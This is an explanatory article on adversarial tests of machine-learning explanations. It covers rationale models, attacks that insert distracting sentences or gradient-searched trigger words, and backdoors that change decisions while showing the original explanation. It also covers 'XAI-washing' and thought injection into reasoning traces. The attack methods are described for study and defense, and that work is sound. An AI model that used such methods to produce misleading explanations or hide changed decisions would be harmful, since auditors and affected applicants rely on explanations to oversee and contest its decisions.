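# Adversarial tests of model explanations, and whether distracting text or reasoning changes a model's decision

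## What an explanation claims and who can tamper with it

An explanation of a machine-learning model's decision is an account of what led the model to it. It may consist of highlighted words, a score for each piece of input, or a passage of written reasoning. Banks, hospitals and courts want explanations because nobody can work out a large model's reasons from its internal numbers. People use them to contest a refusal, find errors in a model, or decide whether to follow its advice. An explanation can be inaccurate by accident or because somebody made it so. An attack is a deliberate change to part of the system, meant to alter the decision, the explanation or both, and the adversary is whoever makes the change. Researchers stage attacks to learn how well explanations withstand them.

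### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and an applicant writes: "I have worked at the same bakery for six years and earn 2,400 euros a month. I missed two credit card payments last spring. I need 15,000 euros for a van." The model refuses the loan.

The bank may have built an extractive rationale model. In such a model, a rationalizer reads the application and selects words or sentences from it as the rationale, here "missed two credit card payments", and a predictor decides from the rationale alone. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, write the selection as a mask m, a string of ones and zeros. The predictor receives only z = m ⊙ e, where e holds the numerical representations of the words and the product blanks out every word whose entry in the mask is 0.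 This design guarantees little more than that the predictor never saw the bakery or the van. The rationalizer did read about them, and the rationale does not explain why six years of steady work did not help the applicant.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. For this applicant the scores might be +0.20 for income, +0.10 for years in the job, −0.45 for the missed payments and −0.15 for the size of the loan. They add up to −0.30, and the bank refuses anything below zero. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) writes this additive property as f(x) = Σ g(f, x)ᵢ, where f is the model, x the input and g the explanation method. Methods compute the scores differently, so the same refusal can come with different scores. Some methods delete or mask a feature and measure the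 change in the output, some use gradients (how steeply the output responds to each feature), and others fit a simple model that approximates the original for inputs similar to this application.

Written reasoning might read, "The income is adequate, but two missed payments within a year point to a risk of default. Refuse." The order of events matters here, as Sun (2026) explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Some systems decide first and then write an explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused the decision. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. In Sun's notation, it draws a trace r from p(r | x) and then an answer ŷ from p(ŷ | x, r). The trace can influence the answer, but the formula also covers a model that would have given the same answer whatever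 the trace contained.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Any of these explanations could satisfy the applicant and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that two properties of explanations should be kept separate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how well it matches the reasons they would give. Faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the decision. If the model refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, "missed two credit card payments" is plausible but unfaithful. If the model had instead learned from old records that people who buy vans default, an attribution that put most of the weight on "van" would be faithful. Loan officers would find it absurd, but the bank's engineers would need to see it. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation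 may be the worst possible outcome when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and believes its explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether the explanation improves a user's decisions does not show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation is highlighted and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Sun treats this benefit to users as a separate property called utility.

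There is also no agreed measure of faithfulness, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out for language models' explanations of their own answers. Two years later, Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating it as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and a tester can only ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. The word also has a second meaning, which can confuse readers of this literature. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), work on hallucination uses "faithfulness" for agreement between a model's output and what the user supplied. A model that summarises the loan application accurately is faithful in this second sense, even if it misreports why it refused the loan.

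### Four outcomes of an attack

Prediction robustness means that the decision stays the same under attack. Explanation robustness means that when the decision stays the same under attack, the explanation does too. In an extractive rationale model, the predictor cannot react to text that the rationalizer leaves out, which might make its predictions more robust. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) examines whether it does. An attack can change the decision, the explanation, both or neither. The table's names for these four outcomes come from Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on explanations.

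| | Explanation unchanged | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision unchanged | No attack: the same refusal for the same stated reason | Prediction-preserving attack: the same refusal, now blamed on the van |
| Decision changed | Explanation-preserving attack: an approval, with the same features highlighted as before | Dual attack: an approval, with new reasons |

When nothing changes, the person relying on the explanation is no worse off, but this doesn't show that the explanation was faithful.

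An attack that changes a model's explanation but not its decision can do harm when somebody acts on the explanation. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, give the example of a model that correctly refuses a loan but states the wrong reason, so the applicant corrects the wrong thing. The same kind of attack can make a fair model look prejudiced or hide a model's prejudice. It also bears on faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg find, much of the field assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. On that assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. The assumption can fail in an extractive rationale model, where the added text may have changed what the predictor saw.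 The new rationale would then be an accurate record of what the predictor saw, even if it looks silly.

In a dual attack, the adversary has to supply a new explanation that fits the new decision, because a mismatch may reveal the attack. If the explanation fits, the reader sees a wrong decision with an argument supporting it.

The explanation-preserving attack is the most dangerous of the four outcomes, because a reviewer who compares today's explanations with last month's finds nothing to look into. Vadillo and colleagues point out that an explanation that fitted the old decision may not fit the new one, and that an adversary can get around this with an ambiguous explanation that fits both. For example, "missed two credit card payments" would look odd beside an approval, but a heat map that only marks income and payment history as important would fit either decision. Stability is also undesirable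 in this case, because under a common test that Sun describes, if inserting a word changes the decision, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

### What the adversary controls

Baniecki and Biecek sort attacks by what the adversary changes: the data, the model, both, or the explanation. They also separate attacks that work only on neural networks from those that work on any model. Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks by how much the adversary can reach, from the input to the model to the whole system. Their scheme covers only explanations that a separate method computes for an existing model, one input at a time, and leaves out models that are interpretable by design. For written reasoning, the list of what an adversary can change must also include the reasoning trace and the wording shown on the screen.

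A loan applicant can change the input just by filling in the form, but finding an addition that works is harder. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the model's weights and gradients and can compute which words will change the output. Zhang and colleagues assume this access, but no influence over training. In a black-box attack, the adversary can only submit inputs and study outputs. Some cases fall between the two. *SoK* (2026), a separate survey on privacy attacks, points out that a service can hide its weights and still return explanations that reveal gradients, which are nearly as useful to an attacker. In Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme, an attack's realism also depends on whether the change must escape notice, whether one change must work on every input, and whether the adversary can reach only part of the input. For an image, escaping notice means limiting how far the pixel values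 may move, but there is no such limit for a sentence in a loan application, which a clerk may read.

Only someone inside the bank or among its suppliers can change the weights, such as a developer, a contractor who trains the model, or somebody who can slip records into the training data. The altered model must also pass acceptance tests, which require it to be about as accurate as the original model or, more strictly, to agree with it on nearly every application, including those the original gets wrong. A backdoor attack changes both the weights and the input. The adversary trains the model to behave normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase under "purpose of loan". Baniecki and Biecek describe a version for each kind of attack in the table. A fooling backdoor changes only the explanation, a red-herring backdoor changes the decision and hides this with a different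 explanation, and a full-disguise backdoor changes the decision but shows the original explanation.

A dishonest model owner can leave the model unchanged and tamper with the explanation method. The owner might compute the explanation scores from a hand-picked set of past applicants, or explain a second, innocuous model while the original keeps making the decisions. Comparing the decisions with the original model's would not reveal the tampering, because the original model still makes them. Baniecki and Biecek call it "XAI-washing" (XAI stands for explainable AI) when a company points to inauthentic explanations to meet a legal requirement.

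Access to the reasoning trace means being able to write part of it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the experimenter places a thought at the start of the trace and lets the model continue, leaving the trace open so that the model has a chance to recover. This procedure, called thought injection, requires an interface that accepts a partly written trace, or control of the machine that runs the model. An applicant with only the form has neither. He can try to influence the trace indirectly by submitting a distractor (text or a task with no bearing on the correct answer) and hoping that the model includes it in its reasoning.

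Someone can change the wording a loan officer reads after the model has finished. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) considers an adversary who leaves the application and the model's answer unchanged but targets the officer's decision, trying to get a person to accept an answer that is already wrong. The adversary can use the prompts that set the explanation's style, malicious fine-tuning or poisoned training data, or middleware, the software between the model and the web page, which can rewrite the text without access to the model's weights.

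### Which explanations should stay the same

Noppel and Wressnegger find that different authors use "explanation robustness" to mean different requirements. They define each notion by a restriction and a constraint. The restriction specifies which pairs of inputs the requirement applies to: all pairs, pairs within a distance δ of each other, pairs that receive the same decision, or pairs that meet both of these conditions. The constraint specifies whether the two explanations must be identical, differ by at most a fixed amount ε, or differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs (Lipschitz continuity). The four restrictions and three constraints make twelve notions, which they arrange in a hierarchy from strict to weak. Three are too strict to be useful. One of these would require the bank to give every refused applicant the same explanation, whatever their circumstances.

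The hierarchy rests on short arguments. For example, if explanations differ by at most K times the distance between inputs, and the inputs lie within δ of each other, then the explanations differ by at most Kδ. With K = 2 and δ = 0.1, the difference cannot exceed 0.2. The reverse does not hold, because a fixed limit of 0.2 lets the explanations for two almost identical applications differ by the full 0.2. A guarantee that holds around one application also may not hold around another. These distances suit incomes better than sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg note that robustness measures are hard to apply to language because words are discrete.

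The choice of notion depends on the adversary. If the adversary keeps the decision and alters the explanation, the bank can apply the requirement only to pairs with the same decision. An adversary willing to alter both can evade that version, so the bank has to apply the requirement to all pairs. Every notion in the hierarchy helps an adversary who wants to change the decision but preserve the explanation, because each one requires explanations to be stable. The bank could instead require the explanation to change by some minimum amount whenever the decision changes, but that would help a dual adversary, who wants a different explanation and does not mind which.

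### The order of work for a tester

A tester should therefore begin by stating what the explanation is used for. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several uses of explanations between people, including checking whether the explainer is correct, assigning blame, and persuading. A refused loan applicant who wants to know what to fix needs the real reason, even if the refusal is correct. A loan officer needs the explanation to help expose wrong decisions. Vadillo and colleagues also consider the reader's expertise and the time available. A novice may accept almost any explanation, while an expert will usually be fooled only by an ambiguous one. If nobody can intervene before the decision takes effect, the adversary needs to change only the decision.

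Next, the tester specifies who the adversary is, what they can change and with what access, and whether they want to keep the decision or the explanation unchanged.

Choosing a test makes sense only after that. If the concern is an applicant who wants an approval and can only type into the form, the tester adds distracting text to applications, counts the decisions that change, and checks whether the explanation points to the added text. If the concern is that the bank is concealing discrimination, that test examines the wrong party, and the auditor has to find out whether the explanations describe the model that actually makes the decisions.

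## Adding distracting text to see whether a rationale model changes its decision

An applicant who can only type into the bank's form can influence the model only by adding text. Suppose he adds, "My brother has never missed a credit card payment." The sentence is irrelevant to his application, so the correct decision is still a refusal. A model that reads the whole application might approve the loan because of the words "never missed a credit card payment". An extractive rationale model could leave the sentence out of the text it passes to its predictor.

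In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Howard Chen and three colleagues at Princeton tested how often distracting text changes a rationale model's decision. Their method is simple enough for a tester to copy. The rationale models were far more robust than an ordinary classifier on beer reviews, but far less robust on hotel reviews.

### Why leaving text out might protect the decision

Chen and colleagues write the two parts of an extractive rationale model as functions. The rationalizer R turns the input x into a mask z = R(x), with one entry for each sentence or, in models that select smaller pieces, for each token (a word or part of a word). The predictor C computes the decision ŷ from the masked input:

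ŷ = C(z ⊙ x)

The letter z means the mask itself here, whereas Zhang and colleagues use it for the text that remains after masking.

The rationalizer is usually trained without labels showing which parts of the input matter. It trains together with the predictor on the correct answers, and is adjusted according to how well the predictor does when given only the selected text. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) gives the standard objective as maximising the mutual information I(Y; Z), which measures how much the selected text Z reduces uncertainty about the label Y. Training usually also penalises long or scattered selections. Any word that predicts the label does well on mutual information, whether or not a person would call it a reason.

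Let A(x) be the input with an attack sentence added. If the rationalizer gives that sentence a zero and otherwise selects the same text as before, the predictor receives the same words and should make the same decision. The design does not guarantee this, because the added sentence changes the positions of the others and interrupts the passage, which may affect the predictor.

The models in this test select a fixed share of the text, so selecting the attack sentence also leaves less room for evidence. With a share of 20%, the rationalizer takes two sentences from a passage of ten. If one of them is the attack sentence, the predictor gains a misleading sentence and loses a relevant one.

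### The attacks, the models and the measures

A rationalizer can only leave out parts of its input, so Chen and colleagues add text and never edit the original. They also wanted to use the same attacks on every model, which ruled out white-box methods. They expected that strong gradient-based attacks would probably break all the models and make comparison pointless. They did not train any of the models on the attacks.

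The weakest of their three "AddText" attacks adds a random sequence of words. Another adds a random sentence from English Wikipedia. The strongest adds a sentence that resembles the input but leaves the correct answer unchanged. For a fact-checking task, the researchers turned the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married" into "Jason Bourne was unmarried" and added it to the passage the model checks the claim against. They added "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable beer review. They put the added text at the start or the end of the original text, and the main results average the two positions.

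The experiments used five datasets. In FEVER the model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. In MultiRC it decides whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right, and in SQuAD it finds the answer in the passage. The rationalizer selects whole sentences in these three datasets and tokens in the other two, Beer and Hotel, which contain reviews. In Beer the model decides whether the reviewer liked the look of the beer, and in Hotel whether the reviewer liked the cleanliness of the hotel.

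Two rationale models took part. VIB (short for variational information bottleneck) samples masks at random during training and minimises

E[−log p(y | z ⊙ x)] + β KL[p(z | x) ‖ p(z)]

The first term is the prediction error. The second, weighted by β, penalizes masks that deviate from a preset share of selected text. After training, VIB selects the highest-scoring sentences or tokens up to that share. SPECTRA (sparse structured text rationalization) computes the best mask within a budget, without sampling. Both use two copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, one as the rationalizer and one as the predictor. For comparison, the researchers trained a full-context model, a single BERT that reads all the text.

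They measured the rationales in two ways. Gold rationale F1 measures plausibility by comparing the model's rationale with the one that people marked. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the selected text that people also marked) and recall (the share of the marked text that the model selected). If people marked four words and the model selects five, including three of those four, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67.

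Attack capture rate is the share of the inserted attack text that the model selects as part of its rationale, averaged over the dataset D:

AR = (1/|D|) Σ |x_adv ∩ (z ⊙ A(x))| / |x_adv|

Here x_adv is the attack sentence. When the rationalizer selects whole sentences, each input counts as 0 or 1, and the average is the share of inputs whose rationale includes the attack. When it selects words, the rate can be misleading. If the rationalizer takes only "tea" from "The tea looks horrible", the rate is one word in four, or 25%. The rate is the same if it takes only "horrible", which is much more likely to change the decision.

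### Smaller losses, but not always better scores

Random words and Wikipedia sentences cost every model only about one or two points, the full-context model included. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that all of them were robust. The crafted sentences did much more damage:

| Dataset | Always giving the commonest answer | Full-context BERT | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 50.7 | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
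| MultiRC | 54.8 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | – | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 68.9 | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 50.0 | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Scores are percentages of correct decisions, except on SQuAD, where they are F1 scores for the words of the answer. Beer is the best case for rationale models. SPECTRA loses 5.7 points there, while the full-context model loses 34.3 and falls below the 68.9% it would get by always giving the most common answer.

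Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust on four of the five datasets because they lose fewer points, but their scores under attack look less favourable. On SQuAD, VIB loses 20.6 points against 28.1 for the full-context model, yet still ends up lower because it started ten points behind. SPECTRA also ends below the full-context model on FEVER. On MultiRC, all three models finish within a point of each other, and SPECTRA loses only 0.5 points partly because its score was already low. Somebody expecting attacks would clearly be better off with a rationale model only on Beer, or with VIB on FEVER.

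This may be partly because the rationalizer has to select 70% of the text on SQuAD, compared with 10% on Beer, so it can leave out less of each SQuAD passage.

### Why the hotel reviews went the other way

On Hotel, SPECTRA's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 51.3%, barely better than chance, while the full-context model's fell from 99.5% to 79.3%. In one example, "My car is very filthy" precedes a review that calls the room small "but it was clean". The rationale model classified the review as negative, although the correct label is positive.

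The cause seems to be the choice of words. The researchers added "My car is" followed by different adjectives and counted how often VIB selected the adjective as part of its rationale. It selected "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time, and "old" or "new" 50% of the time. In the Beer test, where they added "The tea is" followed by "horrible" or "fabulous", it selected the adjective only 20.5% of the time. A model trained to judge cleanliness learns that "clean" and "dirty" nearly always indicate the right answer, and its training didn't require it to check what those words described.

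Word choice only partly explains the effect of distracting text. The Beer model judges appearance, and "The carpet looks really ugly" is about appearance. Yet adding that sentence, or the same sentence with "beautiful" instead of "ugly", to beer reviews only lowered VIB from 93.8% to 83.1%, while the full-context model fell to 61.6%. The Beer rationalizer apparently had some ability to distinguish descriptions of a carpet from descriptions of a beer, or at least relied less on adjectives.

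VIB's accuracy on Hotel fell by nearly 35 points, but neither rationale measure showed much sign of the collapse. Its gold rationale F1 slipped from 23.5 to 22.6. Its attack capture rate was only 18.4%, but selecting a single word from a five-word sentence gives about that rate, and VIB nearly always selected the adjective. For models that select tokens, a tester should also count how often the rationale includes the one word that could change the decision, here the adjective.

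Somebody who sees only the selected words may not notice anything wrong either, because "filthy" is a good reason to call a hotel dirty. Only the full sentence shows that the car was filthy, so an interface should highlight the rationale in the full text and not print it separately. The same applies in the loan example, where "never missed a credit card payment" follows "my brother has".

### Where the sentence goes

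The position of the attack sentence has a large effect that the averages in the table don't show. On SQuAD, VIB scores 72.1 when the attack sentence comes last, a loss of 5 points, and 40.9 when it comes first, a loss of 36.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up a bias from the datasets about where the useful text tends to be. On FEVER and MultiRC, the attack capture rate also falls as the attack sentence moves from the start of the passage towards the end.

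A tester should therefore report results for each position separately, and use the worst result if the adversary can choose the position. The researchers' code, published as *rationale robustness*, has a setting for the insertion point. But the worst position varies between kinds of model. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that distractors could reduce accuracy by up to 60% when placed at the end of the prompt.

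Fixed templates also produce sentences that a human reader would spot at once, such as "The Carey Hayes appears only in scottish comic books," from one of the FEVER attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) instead prompts a language model to insert an unrelated sentence anywhere in the text, so that it blends in naturally and doesn't affect the main ideas. The paper studies models that score texts, not models that select rationales. Its method suits tests in which the attack has to get past a human reader, but someone has to check that the rewritten text still has the same correct answer.

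### Training on human rationales made the models easier to distract

Chen and colleagues tested whether a rationalizer resists distraction better when people have shown it what to select. They used VIB-sup, a version of VIB whose training objective has a third term that penalizes leaving out sentences people marked as the rationale.

The rationales improved by the usual measure. Gold rationale F1 before any attack rose from 36.9 to 50.6 on FEVER and from 15.8 to 36.1 on MultiRC. VIB-sup also made more correct decisions than VIB on clean text, by 2.4 points on FEVER, 3.3 on MultiRC and 9.4 on SQuAD. That advantage disappeared under attack. VIB-sup scored 81.4 on FEVER and VIB scored 82.6, their MultiRC scores differed by at most 0.1, and both scored 56.5 on SQuAD.

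The attack capture rate helps explain the lost advantage. On MultiRC it was 35.8% for VIB and 58.7% for VIB-sup. On FEVER, with the attack sentence at the start, VIB selected it in about 56% of cases and VIB-sup in about 88%. The researchers warn that a model may overfit to human rationales. People checking a claim tend to mark sentences about the same things as the claim, so the rationalizer probably learns to look for sentences that resemble it, including the attack sentence, which the researchers made from the claim.

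The model whose rationales agree better with human ones may be easier to distract, and comparing models on clean text would not reveal this. That risk matters to anyone choosing between products based on their explanations.

### Teaching the rationalizer to leave things out

The researchers then tried augmented rationale training, in which they insert two random Wikipedia sentences at random places in each training passage and penalize the rationalizer for selecting either one. This does not require knowing what the attack will look like. It worked even though the inserted sentences were unrelated to the passage, while the crafted attacks closely resemble it. On FEVER, VIB's drop in score under attack shrank from 5.2 points to 0.6 (87.6% on clean text, 87.0% under attack), and VIB-sup's shrank from 8.8 to 3.9. The paper lists VIB's original drop as 4.2, but its scores of 87.8 on clean text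 and 82.6 under attack differ by 5.2.

A breakdown of the FEVER results can show whether the rationalizer's selections account for this improvement. The researchers sorted the attacked cases by whether VIB's rationale included the gold sentence (the one people marked as evidence) and whether it included the attack sentence, which in this breakdown always comes at the start of the passage.

| VIB's rationale includes | Correct decisions before the training | Share of cases before | Share of cases after |
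|---|---|---|---|
| Gold sentence only | 91.1% | 32% | 65.4% |
| Gold and attack sentences | 83.3% | 34% | 6.0% |
| Neither | 77.7% | 12% | 25.4% |
| Attack sentence only | 73.6% | 22% | 3.2% |

Weighting each group's accuracy by its share before the training gives the overall score under attack:

0.32 × 91.1 + 0.34 × 83.3 + 0.12 × 77.7 + 0.22 × 73.6 ≈ 83.0

Now suppose that the training changed only which sentences the rationalizer selects, and that the predictor is as accurate in each group as before. The new shares then give

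0.654 × 91.1 + 0.060 × 83.3 + 0.254 × 77.7 + 0.032 × 73.6 ≈ 86.7

The reported score is 87.0%, so better selection could account for nearly all of the gain. The match is approximate because the 87.0% also covers attacks at the end of the passage. The same calculation predicts about 88.1% for VIB-sup, but the model scored 86.1%. Either the predictor became less accurate within some of the groups, or the position of the attack affects this model more.

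In the table, missing the gold sentence goes with a larger drop in accuracy than selecting the attack does. VIB is right 91.1% of the time when it selects the gold sentence and avoids the attack. Accuracy is 7.8 points lower (83.3%) when it selects both, and 13.4 points lower (77.7%) when it selects neither. Some of this may be because the groups contain different claims, and a claim with obvious evidence is easier both to find evidence for and to judge. But the attack capture rate alone doesn't show that, after the training, a quarter of the rationales contain neither the attack nor the gold sentence. VIB still gets most of those cases right, so it must be using something other than the sentence that people consider decisive.

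The full-context model helps test whether leaving the attack out of the predictor's input protects a model. One version of it, trained on human rationales, also marks the sentences it considers relevant, but its decision does not depend on the marking. On FEVER, augmented rationale training reduced this model's loss from the attack by only 1.7 points, compared with 4.6 for VIB and 4.9 for VIB-sup, as one would expect if leaving the attack out helps. The pattern reversed on MultiRC, where the full-context model's loss fell by 3.0 points, VIB's by 1.5 and VIB-sup's by 0.4.

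### Adversarial training without a shield

Another way to make decisions harder to change is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered inputs. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, apply it to a model whose classifier reads the whole text and decides first. A second component then marks the rationale, using the decision as one of its inputs. This is not an extractive rationale model in the sense used here, and because the decision is made before the rationale is marked, leaving words out of the rationale cannot protect the decision.

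The training alters texts in two ways. In the first, a program swaps names, places and numbers outside the human rationale, on the assumption that this leaves the correct label unchanged. An untreated BERT classifier can fail on such changes. It went from "positive" to "negative" on a film review after a program had swapped its names and numbers, although the words "very enjoyable" were still there. The second way adds a small disturbance δ to the numerical representations of the words. The training searches for the disturbance that raises the error L most and adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce that error:

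min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

Li and colleagues tested their model on 100 film reviews with three published attacks that replace words until the decision changes. Under one attack, PWWS, ordinary BERT classified 3 of the 100 reviews correctly and their model classified 38. They report this as a fall in the attack's success rate from 96.67% to 26.92%. The first figure matches the counts, since BERT had 90 reviews right before the attack and lost 87 of them. The second requires their model to have had 52 reviews right before the attack, but the same table gives its accuracy on clean text as 94%. Starting from 94 correct reviews, the attack would have succeeded about 60% of the time. Going from 3 correct reviews to 38 is still an improvement, but the reported success rates exaggerate it.

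Li and colleagues also conclude that robust models give better rationales. Without the adversarial training, agreement with human rationales on the film reviews fell from 50.6 to 47.7. The training therefore made rationales more plausible on clean text, but they did not test whether the rationale stays the same under attack. The results for VIB-sup are a reason not to assume that a model with more human-like rationales is also more robust.

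### Rationale models since 2022

BERT is tiny by present standards, so nobody should apply the percentages above to a current system. The design of rationale models has changed less than the language models they use. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) and *Breaking Free from MMI* both still define the rationale as a mask multiplied by the input, learned from the task's labels. A rationalizer trained that way can still learn to treat "dirty" as decisive whatever the word describes, so the hotel test remains worth running on newer models.

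*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) tests a different weakness. Its attacker selects words from the existing text, without adding any, to push the predictor towards a chosen class. If the attack works, the predictor has learned to treat words as signals that may have nothing to do with the label. After the training that the paper proposes, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. This result is encouraging, but because the attack used only words already in the input, it provides little evidence of what would happen if an applicant added a sentence.

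In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B also picks out rationales, either after seeing two examples or after further training on the labels. Most of its answers had the correct format. Ross et al. (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that producing their own rationales can make models less robust, depending on the model's family and size and on what the rationales contain. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models explained a decision by editing the input so that their own decision would change. Guiding them with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to human reasoning, but less faithful.

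If an extractive rationale model leaves the attack sentence out of its rationale, the tester at least knows that the predictor did not read it. When a single language model both decides and gives its rationale, it reads the attack sentence even if the rationale omits it. The tester therefore has to compare the model's decisions with and without the sentence to see whether it had an effect.

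## Changing the rationale while the decision stays the same

Inserted text can also change a model's rationale without changing its decision. The bank's model would still refuse the loan, but its rationale would be some commas and the word "however" instead of "missed two credit card payments". A test that only counts changed decisions would not detect this change.

Zhang and colleagues built an attack for this case, UAT2E (short for "universal adversarial triggers to attack the explanations"). It searches for a set of trigger words that disturb the rationale when inserted into a text. The triggers are universal because the same words go into every text in a dataset.

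### How the search for trigger words works

The search looks for the triggers a that maximise

E_x[D_z(z_adv, z_x) − β · D_y(ŷ_adv, ŷ_x)]

Here z_x and z_adv are the rationales before and after the attack, and ŷ_x and ŷ_adv are the corresponding decisions. D_z is the mean squared difference between the rationales. D_y is the cross-entropy between the decisions, which grows as the model gives less probability to its original decision. E_x averages over the dataset. β controls how heavily triggers are penalized for changing the decision, and the researchers set it to 0.9.

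The text with triggers is longer than the original, so the two masks don't line up. The researchers therefore compare the new mask, m_adv, with a label sequence, a reference mask of the same length as the new text. The attack has two versions:

- Untargeted: minimise −D_z(m_adv, m*_nt) + β · D_y. The label sequence m*_nt is the old mask with zeros where the triggers went in. The search pushes the new mask away from it, counting only the original words.
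- Targeted: minimise D_z(m_adv, m*_t) + β · D_y. The label sequence m*_t has a 1 for every trigger word and a 0 for everything else, and the search pulls the new mask towards it.

The untargeted version succeeds if the rationalizer drops its old selection, whatever it selects instead. The targeted version is meant to make the rationalizer select only the triggers.

The search starts with 25 trigger words, all copies of one vocabulary entry. For each trigger word in turn, the program computes the gradient of the loss (the quantity it is minimising) and moves the word's numerical representation a step in the direction that should lower the loss. The resulting point rarely matches a real word, so the program tries the 15 nearest vocabulary entries on the dataset and keeps whichever lowers the loss most. One round takes 25 × 15 = 375 trials, and the search runs for at most 100 rounds.

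In a smaller comparison on VIB, HotFlip, an older gradient method for proposing words, did about as well as proposing words at random. A tester who uses a weak search may mistake the search's failure for evidence that the model is robust.

### A ten-word example

Suppose an application reads "I missed two credit card payments but earn enough now", and the rationalizer selects "missed two credit card payments". The adversary adds "however time" at the start and "same though" at the end. The rationalizer now selects "however", "time", "card", "payments", "but" and "same".

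| Mask | however time | I missed two credit card payments but earn enough now | same though |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | – | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | – |
| Untargeted label sequence | 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 |
| Targeted label sequence | 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 |
| After the attack | 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 |

The rationale contains three of the four trigger words, so the attack capture rate is 3/4, or 75%. Among the original ten words, "missed", "two" and "credit" have left the rationale and "but" has entered it. These four changes make the untargeted difference 4/10 = 0.4. The new mask differs from the targeted label sequence in four of fourteen places, so that difference is about 0.29.

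If the model still gives the refusal a probability of 90%, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, and the untargeted attack scores 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.105 ≈ 0.31. If the probability of refusal falls to 30%, the cross-entropy is about 1.20 and the score is about −0.68. The rationale changes equally in both cases, but the search would reject the triggers in the second case if they had the same effect across the dataset.

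### Two hundred tests

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on five rationale models: VIB, SPECTRA, RNP, FR and DR. RNP has the basic two-part design, FR uses one encoder (the network that reads the text) for both the rationalizer and the predictor, and DR trains the two parts at different speeds. The datasets were FEVER, MultiRC, Beer, Hotel (here the models judged the hotel's location) and Movie (film reviews). Each model was tested with both BERT and a GRU, an older kind of network, and trained both with and without human rationales. With two versions of the attack, that makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 200 tests.

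All the models were fragile and shifted their selections towards trigger words, punctuation and other uninformative text. The researchers attribute this to two known weaknesses.

One weakness is degeneration, in which the rationalizer selects meaningless tokens and the predictor still bases its decision on them. It begins in training, when the predictor adapts to the noise that a half-trained rationalizer selects. In an extreme case, the rationalizer could select commas in positive reviews and full stops in negative ones, and the predictor could learn to infer the label from the punctuation. The other weakness is spurious correlation, in which the rationalizer selects text that tends to accompany the label but isn't a reason for it, such as praise for a beer's taste when the task is to rate its appearance.

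On Beer, 57.0% of the affected texts showed degeneration with RNP, and 48.1% showed spurious correlation with DR. On Hotel, the figures were 66.6% for degeneration with FR and 68.4% for spurious correlation with RNP. These percentages exclude texts that the attack did not affect, so they are higher than the attack's success rate across all texts.

Using BERT did not protect the rationales. On the datasets with whole-sentence rationales, BERT models agreed with people better than GRU models did before the attack. They generally lost more points under attack, but the loss was a smaller share of their starting score. Training on human rationales didn't help either. Those models selected more triggers and dropped words that people had marked. The researchers suggest that better models supply more accurate gradients, which makes the search more effective. If so, part of this weakness would matter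 only against an adversary who can compute gradients.

They also trained RNP on the altered texts that Li and colleagues had used to make decisions harder to change. This did not clearly make the rationales more stable, and on the Movie dataset the attack affected the GRU version more than before. A tester can therefore learn little about a model's explanations from a supplier's evidence that the model's decisions withstand attack.

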